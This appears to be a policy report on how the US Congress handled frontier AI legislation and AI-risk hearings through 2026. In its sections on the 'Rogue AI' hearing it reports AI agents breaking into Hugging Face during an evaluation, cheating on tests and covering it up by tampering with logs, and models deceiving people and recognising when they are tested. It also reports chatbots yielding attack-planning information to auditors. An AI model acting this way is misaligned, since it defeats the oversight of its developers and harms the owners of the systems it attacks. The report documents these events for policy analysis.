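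The House Science Committee probably approved only some of the eleven bills in this package, though news coverage is inconsistent. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) opens by reporting that eleven bills cleared House Science in July, but later explains that the draft's authors split it into eleven bills, routed each to the relevant committee, and saw those assigned to House Science clear it over the summer. Both accounts can be right only if House Science received all eleven. That seems unlikely because the package includes teacher training and workforce programmes, subjects on which the House Education and Workforce Committee has a strong claim. The article doesn't give the number that House Science approved. None of the bills had reached the House floor by September 17.

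House Science oversees federal research and technology programmes, so its bills mostly concern what the government itself does. The duties on AI companies and the limits on state law went elsewhere. Splitting the draft let the less controversial parts advance, but if the risk rules had stayed in the same bill as the research money, supporters of research would have had a reason to press for a hearing on both. Obernolte hoped to reunite the pieces later in a single bill that could get a floor vote in December.

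### The FRONTIER Act at Energy and Commerce

The risk rules became the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft. Obernolte is the sponsor, though people often call it the Trahan and Obernolte bill. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports five original cosponsors, including Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which received the bill.

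The bill's requirements would increase with a company's revenue and AI spending. Every company that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model would have to publish a report on the model and report serious incidents. Those with gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years would also be subject to the safety framework and annual audit. Only companies with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion would have to retain a licensed verifier.

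The verifier would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm would have to result from one of a few causes, such as help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

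If the verifier found that such a risk was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then order the company to suspend work on the model. Unlike the ban on release in S. 2938, the order could cover internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. The company could demand a quick administrative hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds by any other means.

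Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, chaired the committee while the bill waited. He may have had little time, because Obernolte introduced it on July 23, just before the August recess, and the House then sat for only part of September before leaving for the campaign. Speaker Johnson had also said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", which did not encourage a Republican chair to hurry. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who supports the bill, and 106 other Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards, but Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act.

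On September 17 Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing when the House returned in November. It probably didn't happen. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), published on December 1, covers what happened to the FRONTIER Act that month in some detail but doesn't mention a hearing, and neither does the Associated Press' survey of AI bills three days later. A roundup can miss a minor session, but it probably wouldn't miss the first hearing on the leading House AI bill.

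Democrats won both chambers on November 3, and on November 19 Trahan released a summary of a new version of the bill. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would widen the duty to report safety incidents and subject companies to disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop further AI with little human involvement.

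The largest change concerns state law, where the proposal has moved twice since June.

| Version | What states could not do | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion draft, June 4 | Regulate how companies build AI models, for three years unless Congress renewed the limit | Regulate how people use AI, and apply general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights |
| FRONTIER Act, July 23 | Impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports | Everything else, including laws protecting minors and rules on the state's own use of AI |
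| Trahan's new version, November 19 | Apply rules weaker than the federal ones | Apply rules more protective than the federal ones |

The July text narrowed the subjects on which federal law would override state law. According to Rep. Trahan's office, this answered the main concern of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that now backs the bill. The November version instead sets a federal minimum that states may exceed, which Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls "floor preemption". If federal law required one audit a year and a state required two, the state law would probably fall under the July text, because it adds an obligation, but would stand under the November version. The November version requires someone to decide which law is more protective, which would be difficult if, for example, a state required more frequent audits but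 let companies keep the results secret.

The redraft made a hearing in the last weeks of 2026 less useful to everyone involved. Guthrie would have been taking testimony on wording that the bill's main Democratic cosponsor was replacing. Trahan could wait until January, when Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, is positioned to become chair (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). If she then introduces the bill herself, its sponsor will be a majority-party member of the committee that receives it, but the bill may have lost the Republican support that made it the leading House proposal.

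### The kill switch and the ban

The other two proposals have strong advocates but no committee history in the public record. Lieu's kill switch bill relies on the Department of Homeland Security, which gives the House Homeland Security Committee the best claim to jurisdiction. Lieu promoted the bill publicly through September and, Solender reports, privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House. That committee could hold hearings on any AI bill, including ones on kill switches, but the House would have to decide whether bills could be referred to it.

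In November Nathaniel Moran, his Republican partner, became a co-chair of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. The caucus plans to help write AI bills and to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Because it is a voluntary group, it cannot mark up a bill or send one to the floor, but it can make a chair's decision easier by showing that members of both parties want a hearing.

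The Associated Press reports that in the first week of December Sanders called for treating AI development as a national emergency, and he is likely to chair the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee from January. That would let him hold hearings on subjects such as AI and workers, whichever committee receives his bill. If the bill goes to Commerce, he will have a committee of his own but no control over the bill, as Hawley did.

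### Writing a bill by negotiation

The proposal with the most powerful backers had no public text. In 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated a bill on the risks of advanced AI. Thune controlled the Senate's floor schedule and Cruz chaired the committee most likely to receive the bill, so they could have moved it faster than any other sponsors.

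Klobuchar announced the plan on July 30 at a hearing on fibre-optic networks and cyber threats, saying that she and Thune would advance a bill "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). On September 10, Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the senators might introduce it the following week. A day later, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) called the bill the most likely vehicle for action that year but described disputes over how far it should go.

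According to leaked details, the senators wanted a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, reported that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were meeting it. The draft would also include the power to block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan. Under S. 2938 the government would run the tests, but under this draft developers would have to produce the evidence, much of it presumably from their own evaluations. Without a published text, nobody outside the talks could tell how good that evidence would have to be.

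The negotiations stalled within three weeks. On September 29 Cruz and Klobuchar told Semafor (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated. He explained that "we don’t yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* relays a Punchbowl News report that disagreements with Anthropic had also put an agreement on hold.

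None of these accounts mentions a planned hearing. Cruz spoke only of a markup, to be held once the negotiators had agreed. The senators would settle the text in private, introduce it, and bring it to the committee when they had the votes. Witnesses would have had little to add unless a senator wanted to reopen the deal. The White House could also hold up the committee's work. In July Cruz was reportedly aiming for a markup of AI bills on the 29th, but he had not scheduled one, and according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, he would probably need the administration's approval first.

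Negotiating in private lets senators who need 60 votes trade more freely, because they don't have to defend each concession in public. A majority leader who helped write a bill is also likely to find time for it. But private talks don't inform other senators in the ways a hearing could. In Diermeier and Feddersen's model, for example, the floor learns from a committee's willingness to bear the burden of a hearing, and here the committee would have borne none. Senators outside the talks would have had to trust the negotiators, or read the text quickly and form their own view.

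Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Commerce, may now be the person who matters most. Roll Call reported on October 7 that she was not involved in negotiating Thune's bill. That day she published her own six-point framework, without legislative text. NIST would set standards for frontier models, and the government and third parties would test the models continuously. An aide suggested that national security experts might test whether a model could help design a biological weapon, while outside testers might be better placed to check whether agents deceive their operators or escape a test environment. Developers would have to report unsafe recursive self-improvement. The framework left penalties for later, and the aide said it could become more than one bill.

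The election made Cantwell the likely chair, so the text the three negotiators could not finish will probably have to go through her. The senators may hold similar views on testing. Cruz has said he wants a role for "independent judges" of AI safety, and Cantwell wants independent audits. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, lists robust third-party evaluation among his priorities. They disagree more clearly about state laws, since Cruz wants a federal standard to address what he calls a "burgeoning patchwork" of such laws.

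Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee on AI to bring the discussion together. According to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, Cruz responded that taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense", but he hoped that the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. Some incoming House chairs were lobbying against a similar panel to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues, much as energy chairs did in 1980. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, so a bill on frontier models will need at least four Republican votes to end debate.

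## Hearings on AI risk called without a bill

While the evaluation bills waited in committee, members of Congress heard a good deal about the same subject at hearings that weren't about a specific bill. A chair can call such a hearing without a referral if the committee has a plausible claim to the subject. AI affects so many areas that committees on the judiciary, commerce, science, oversight and homeland security have each found such a claim.

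| Date | Session | Chair | Committee's claim | Witnesses | Likeliest reason for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Blumenthal (D) | Technology and the law | Altman (OpenAI), Montgomery (IBM), Marcus | Chair's interest, after ChatGPT |
| July 25, 2023 | Same | Blumenthal | Same | Amodei (Anthropic), Bengio, Russell | Chair's interest |
| September 12, 2023 | Same | Blumenthal | Same | Smith (Microsoft), Dally (Nvidia), Hartzog | Chair's own framework |
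| September 17, 2024 | Same | Blumenthal | Same | Toner, Saunders, Mitchell, Harris | Complaints by former laboratory staff |
| May 8, 2025 | Senate Commerce | Cruz (R) | Commerce, science and technology | Altman, Su (AMD), Intrator (CoreWeave), Smith | Chair's interest, after Chinese progress in AI |
| December 17, 2025 | Two House Homeland Security subcommittees | Ogles and Brecheen (R) | Cybersecurity | Graham (Anthropic) and others | Spying campaign that used an AI model |
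| January 14, 2026 | House Science subcommittee | Obernolte (R) | Federal research and standards | Kratsios (White House) | Administration's AI plan |
| April 16, 2026 | House Oversight subcommittee (roundtable) | Burlison (R) | Almost any subject | Atkinson, Beall, Overton and others | Chair's interest |
| June 4, 2026 | House Homeland Security subcommittee | Ogles (R) | Cybersecurity | Joyce (Google), Meserole, Cable, Guariglia | Chair's interest in AI and cyberattacks |
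| September 30, 2026 | Senate Homeland Security subcommittee | Hawley (R) | Attacks on the United States | Painter, Hobbhahn, Ohm, Gaudette, Kokotajlo | Hugging Face break-in and chair's interest |

### Blumenthal's subcommittee

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Senator Richard Blumenthal, chair of the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, began a series of AI hearings with Josh Hawley, the ranking member. At the first one, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, asked for a safety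 review before wide release, like the one for new drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the models themselves.

In July, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that AI might help many more people carry out a biological attack within two or three years. He asked for compulsory testing and auditing of new models, but said that the science of testing was at an early stage and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology needed money to develop it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed an off switch that operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers, as OpenAI's agents did three years later, or copied itself.

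The September 2023 hearing came four days after Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework that included licences for the most advanced models. Brad Smith of Microsoft supported licensing. William Dally of Nvidia told the senators that uncontrollable general-purpose AI was science fiction. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, was more concerned that measures such as transparency and audits would leave the companies' power intact if lawmakers stopped there. The framework had no legislative text, so the hearing doesn't count as one on a discussion draft, but it came closer than any other in the table.

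A year later the subcommittee invited people who had left the industry. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, testified that the company had put speed ahead of rigour, and that for long periods hundreds of its engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen its most advanced models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and former employees of Google and Meta also testified. That June, Saunders and other current and former laboratory staff had published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. The hearing is therefore a fairly good example of what McCubbins and Schwartz call fire-alarm oversight, in which Congress responds to complaints from outside.

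No AI accident preceded any of these four hearings. They seem to have taken place because Blumenthal, the chair, was interested in AI risk, since the subcommittee's focus changed under a new chair. After Republicans won the Senate, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee replaced him in January 2025. In May 2025 the subcommittee, whose jurisdiction had not changed, held a hearing on AI-generated fakes of people's voices and faces, with the country singer Martina McBride as a witness.

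### Republican chairs before the break-in

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. Four months later, Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". All four witnesses were executives of American technology companies, and none tested or criticised models for a living. Cruz asked Altman what would happen if the United States copied Europe and made companies get government approval first. Altman replied that it would be disastrous. In 2023 he had volunteered the idea of a licensing agency. That agency would have covered only the most capable models, so the two proposals weren't identical, but each of his answers also suited what the chair wanted to hear.

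In January 2026, the House Science subcommittee on research and technology, chaired by Jay Obernolte, questioned Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, at a hearing on the administration's AI Action Plan. The plan relies on the government's AI standards centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers. The committee oversees the centre's parent agency, so it could have examined how those evaluations worked. Kratsios was the only witness, so no one who ran the tests testified.

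A House Oversight subcommittee held the April 2026 roundtable. The full committee mainly oversees the federal government, but House rules let it investigate almost anything. The Associated Press reported that Eric Burlison, the Missouri Republican who opened the session, praised the industry and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Several other members voiced worry about Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had recently restricted to selected customers because of the model's hacking ability. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel thought the country might be engineering its own destruction.

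Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI would kill anyone in the room, but he wanted the government to fund safety research because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work". Spencer Overton, a law professor, told members that constituents expected them, not companies, to provide protection. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put guardrails in place. The session was a roundtable, so no one could force a vote.

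The House Homeland Security Committee's *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) announced a hearing for June 4 on how frontier models and AI agents were changing cybersecurity. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) opens by acknowledging the chair, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, and the ranking member, Delia Ramirez of Illinois. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large AI developers set up. According to *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), the other witnesses included Google's head of threat intelligence and the founder of a software security company. Two of the witnesses came from a frontier developer or its trade body. The subcommittee, which is responsible for the security of American networks, held the hearing five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked one of those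 networks.

### July to September 2026

The break-in fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event, so the events of that summer can be used to test his theory. The theory predicts that attention will surge soon after such an event, and that the effects will be greater where a group has a proposal ready. Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill had been pending for ten months by then.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days before the hearing |
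|---|---|---|
| July 11–13 | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face during an internal test | 81 to 79 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 76 |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that an agent built on its models was responsible | 71 |
| By August 10 | House Democrats send OpenAI 23 questions | 51 |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports | 35 |
| September 8 | Jacob Coxon quits Anthropic with a public warning | 22 |
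| September 10 | Hawley opens an investigation | 20 |
| September 12 | Amodei publishes an essay urging companies to slow down | 18 |
| September 14 | Congress returns from its summer recess | 16 |
| September 16 | Date set for Sanders's private briefing for senators | 14 |
| September 25 | OpenAI receives Hawley's invitation for Altman | 5 |
| September 29 | AI executives sign a voluntary accord at the White House | 1 |
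| September 30 | Hawley's hearing on "Rogue AI" | 0 |

In its technical report that August, OpenAI gave the dates of the attack and of Hugging Face's disclosure. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI made its own disclosure on July 21, two days before Ted Lieu introduced his kill switch bill.

Outsiders quickly asked for an inquiry. On July 30, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) argued that the break-in resulted from OpenAI's own choices, including its decision to run the test with the usual safeguards switched off. But the House had already left for the summer. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that House Democrats could only write letters. They asked, among other things, whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. They also wanted AI chief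 executives to testify under oath, which Stanciuc's article presents as something only Speaker Johnson could arrange. Several Republican chairs also had the formal power to call such a hearing, but the article may be right in practice, since few of them would have done so against the Speaker's wishes.

Coxon's warning came when members were about to return. He had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in the race to build systems that improve themselves. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, described a rush of proposals the next day, including a call by Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, for a special session of Congress on AI. A policy adviser told the Journal that this was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. Members of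 Blumenthal's subcommittee had heard from several, and Saunders had made similar accusations under their questioning two years earlier with much less effect. Coxon's message wasn't obviously more alarming, but he had the advantage of speaking eight weeks after an AI system had done what researchers had warned about.

Most of what followed in September happened through letters and private briefings. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess OpenAI's models, according to Scripps News. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on frontier AI testing. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that Sanders had invited the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra to speak to senators for an hour.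 Schumer and Sanders were in the minority, so neither could call an official hearing on AI. A briefing was the closest alternative available to them, and it left no public record.

The election calendar further limited what the House could do. According to the Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, the House had four legislative days between its return and its departure for the campaign. House chairs must normally give a week's notice before a hearing, so a chair who wanted to hold one in that time would have had to announce it during the summer recess or shorten the notice. The day before the House returned, Johnson told CNN that an emergency session to regulate AI would mean losing the race to China.

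### Seventy-one days

Hawley held his hearing 71 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and it appears to be the first about the incident itself. In between, Senator Amy Klobuchar brought up AI legislation at a July 30 hearing on fibre-optic networks. Kratsios also appeared before the House Science Committee again shortly before the August recess, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. The article describes discussion of research grants and fusion energy and does not mention the break-in.

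Ten weeks is slow for an event of this size. In early 2020, committees turned to the coronavirus within weeks. A closer comparison is November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign. Thirty-four days later, two House Homeland Security subcommittees questioned Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities. That incident happened while Congress was in session.

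The recess accounts for most of the difference. Hawley held his hearing 16 days after Congress returned, about as soon as one would expect counting from then. Committees can hold hearings during a recess, but members are usually in their home states, and in an election year they are campaigning. Recesses can't explain everything, though. The House came back in November, and coverage up to December 4 mentions no House hearing devoted to the break-in. In the same period, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang of Nvidia in public within weeks of the news about his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy.

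One possible explanation is that Republican chairs responded faster to events that involved China. The spying campaign and the Nvidia affair both involved China and fitted the party's view of AI as a contest between nations. In the Hugging Face break-in, an American company failed to control its own models, which suggested a need for regulation that the President opposed. This would explain why the break-in produced so few hearings even though it clearly frightened members of both parties. But three cases are too few to establish the explanation, and the Nvidia affair also drew interest as a scandal.

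The start of Hawley's investigation is also hard to attribute to the break-in alone. He wrote to Altman 51 days after OpenAI's disclosure, but only two days after Coxon's resignation and 15 days after the detailed reports. He may have been reacting to any of these, or preparing for the return of Congress. Kingdon's policy window, which depends on several conditions at once, fits this sequence better than a single-event explanation.

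Events therefore explain much of the hearing's timing, but not who held it, because every chair in Congress had read the same news. Cruz's committee had the evaluation bill, and the House Homeland Security Committee had the kill switch bill and a subcommittee that had just studied the subject, but neither committee held a public hearing on the break-in. Hawley did, although neither subcommittee he chaired had an AI testing bill. He had been Blumenthal's partner in 2023, had sponsored the evaluation bill in 2025 and had already used another subcommittee for a hearing on chatbots.

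### How a disaster-management subcommittee got the subject

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) page lists the session under its Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census, whose name doesn't mention AI. The parent committee, which Rand Paul chairs, covers homeland security, and the hearing's full title, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", presented the break-in as a homeland security matter. An autonomous attack on a computer network could become a disaster, for example if it shut down hospitals, so a subcommittee that prepares for disasters could take up the subject.

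The committee also has a permanent subcommittee on investigations, which seems a more natural place to investigate a company. Blumenthal, its senior Democrat, had also written to Altman about the incident, but as a member of the minority he could not schedule a hearing. Hawley chairs both the disaster subcommittee and the Judiciary subcommittee on crime. The crime subcommittee could also have held the hearing, since unauthorised access to a computer is a federal crime, and it isn't clear why he chose the disaster subcommittee instead.

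He combined the hearing with a formal inquiry. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that he sent OpenAI a letter with 16 questions, with answers due by October 1. He held the hearing a day before that deadline, so the senators may not have had the answers when they questioned the witnesses. The letter and the hearing illustrate the two uses of oversight that political scientists describe, since written answers would give the subcommittee information and a televised session would give its chair a platform while AI was in the news.

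### What the witnesses said about testing

None of the five witnesses, who testified under oath, represented an AI company. Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the invitation had arrived the Friday before and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

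Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, gave the most detailed account of the break-in. He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he also told the senators that policymakers needed reliable information about what people had observed AI systems doing.

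According to Painter, the attack was a side effect of the agents cheating on the tests and trying to hide it. They spent days covering up the cheating, including by interfering with logs and disguising how they had completed their tasks. This matters for any law that relies on evaluation, because the agents attacked the test itself, and a government laboratory that received only their scores would have had misleading data.

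Painter also said that human supervision is difficult because the agents can do tasks that would take human experts days, and they produce so much activity so quickly that companies rely on other AI systems to watch them. Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Painter asked companies and the government to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave.

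Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. He said that researchers already see models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. He asked for independent evaluations during development and while a company uses a model internally. Evaluations during internal use would fill an important gap. The agents in July ran partly on a prototype that OpenAI hadn't released, so a test required only before release would have come too late.

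He also wanted companies to preserve the models' written chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models produce before they act, because evaluators can read it for signs of deception. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. Researchers had already found reasoning in one OpenAI model that was partly not in English and not fully understandable. He said one could train another model to translate it, but he called that a brittle solution.

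Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, cast the most doubt on evaluation. He testified that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so their behaviour in tests will soon provide almost no evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. He said the agents that attacked Hugging Face had received reasonable-looking scores on tests of whether they pursued the goals their developers intended. He also complained that METR could investigate only one incident and had six days on the premises, although by his account there had been several rogue swarms, at least one of which seriously compromised OpenAI's own systems.

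His first recommendation, more transparency, was close to Painter's. His second was to reduce the share of computing power used to automate AI research, which he estimated at about half at OpenAI and Anthropic, to perhaps 10%. His claims about the other swarms are harder to check than Painter's figures, and nobody from OpenAI was there to answer them. If he is right about test awareness, a mandatory testing programme could reassure lawmakers without making anyone safer. Hobbhahn's proposals partly answer this objection, because an evaluator inside the company can watch a model do its ordinary work instead of relying on tests.

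The other two witnesses said less about testing. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said that negligence and product liability law might already apply to rogue agents. Criminal law is harder to use because hacking offences usually require proof of a person's intent. He urged senators to consider strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms even if nobody was careless. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system had directed the attacker to the utility's control network and rapidly tried thousands of passwords, but the utility had changed its default passwords. He said many small American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks.

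### Where the senators disagreed

Hawley spent much of the hearing on liability. The day before, he had announced a bill to make companies responsible for agents they design recklessly. The government technology publication MeriTalk reported that he declined to say whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and that he objected to executives who talked about the end of the world while avoiding responsibility for ordinary damage. He also rejected their requests for an antitrust exemption and a role in writing the rules.

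Blumenthal used his time to promote the evaluation bill that he and Hawley had introduced a year earlier. He also mocked the accord that AI companies had signed at the White House that week, which Trump had called morally binding, because a company could stop feeling bound. The event didn't lead Hawley, the chair, back to the evaluation bill, although Kingdon's account would suggest that it should have. Hawley may have judged that liability was easier to explain, or that a new liability bill was more likely to reach a committee he sits on.

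The sharpest disagreement was about China, and it didn't follow party lines. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, also stressed competition. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared some of their concern and said policymakers faced a difficult choice. Gallego disputed the premise, arguing that a government that tightly restricts the internet and social media was unlikely to let rogue agents loose in its own economy.

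Andy Kim, the subcommittee's ranking member, raised the problem that lawmakers don't know how many incidents companies have kept to themselves, which questioning could not solve. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked the witnesses about incident reporting and information sharing, so there was some agreement across the parties on finding out more. Krishnan reported that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

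### After the election

Democrats won both chambers on November 3, so Hawley will lose both of his subcommittee chairs in January. Kim is well placed to chair the subcommittee that held the hearing, if the new majority keeps it.

Cruz meanwhile planned a classified briefing for his Commerce Committee in November. Brugger reported in *Classified briefing set to include embattled Commerce official is postponed* that the topics included Anthropic's Mythos model, the Hugging Face incident, what the government knew about loss-of-control events that were not public, and new powers that Congress might grant. That agenda is closer to the subject of the evaluation bills than that of any public hearing in 2026. Classifying the briefing was probably partly justified, since it was to cover secret incidents. Cruz's staff then postponed it after one of the officials due to appear became caught up in the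 Nvidia affair. The email to members apparently gave no reason, but the affair was probably the cause.

Democrats' attention also shifted. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' statements about the technology investigations they plan. The entries from November 24 to December 1 concern Nvidia, the surveillance technology used by the Department of Homeland Security, and Google's treatment of schools that disable AI. None concerns the testing of frontier models. Public statements are a poor guide to what committees are preparing in private, but these suggest that the break-in was no longer a top priority within four months.

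Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to lead the House Science Committee, told FedScoop that her legislative priorities were quantum technology, fusion and AI. Her oversight plans mostly concern the administration's cuts to research, so a hearing on how the government tests models would have to compete with that work. Maria Cantwell is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which has the strongest claim to the subject. She has already published an AI framework that the committee describes as a response to catastrophic risks and other harms.

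Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, has the most specific plan. According to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*, she intends to hold hearings in the new Congress to follow up a November report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. At her request, the office tried to get four leading chatbots to help plan terrorist attacks. The chatbots resisted at first, but within 12 hours all four had produced potentially useful information on targets, equipment and methods. OpenAI objected that the auditors had tested an older model and that its safeguards have since improved.

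Unlike Hawley, Hassan commissioned the event she plans to hold a hearing about. A lawmaker who can order a test doesn't have to wait for an accident and can choose a date when Congress is in session. If the hearing takes place, it will also be unusual because its main evidence will be the results of a risk evaluation by an auditor that works for Congress.

### The dispute over a select committee

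A select committee is a panel that one chamber creates for a particular subject, often for a limited time. A joint select committee has members from both chambers. The resolution that creates the committee sets its powers, including whether it can receive bills.

The idea began in the House before the election, when Lieu and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, met Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, in early September to discuss a select committee on AI if Democrats won. Gallego was proposing something similar in the Senate. In November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado made the idea a condition of his support in a letter to Schumer and Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the new Senate majority. He wrote that Democrats had "a two-year audition" before the presidential election. He had not yet endorsed either candidate, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV.

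Van Hollen supported a new committee because he thought AI affects too many areas for one existing panel. Schumer's spokeswoman said that he was working closely with the incoming committee heads on an AI agenda, which implied that those committees would keep the work. Two likely chairs were cautious. Ron Wyden, who expects to lead the Finance Committee, wanted to see which topics the new committee would cover, and Sanders didn't immediately endorse it. Cruz, who was about to lose his chairmanship, opposed it for reasons similar to those of any chair whose committee would lose a subject.

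The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues for a joint committee in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. Its main concern is AI systems that do the research needed to build their successors, which it considers urgent enough to justify a special panel. The practical argument for the committee is that a chair whose only subject is AI has a reason to keep holding hearings when news coverage shifts to other subjects, as it did in November. Hawley's hearing, by contrast, depended on one interested senator who chaired a subcommittee.

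Past experience gives less reason to expect a new AI committee to advance bills. The House had a bipartisan AI task force of 24 members in the previous Congress, with Obernolte as chair and Lieu as co-chair, and its members are still trying to turn its proposals into law. In June 2025, the House select committee on competition with China heard from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, about the dangers of very advanced AI, but that committee has no power to approve bills. A new AI committee on the same model could hold only non-legislative hearings, and the evaluation bills would stay with the chairs who have them now.

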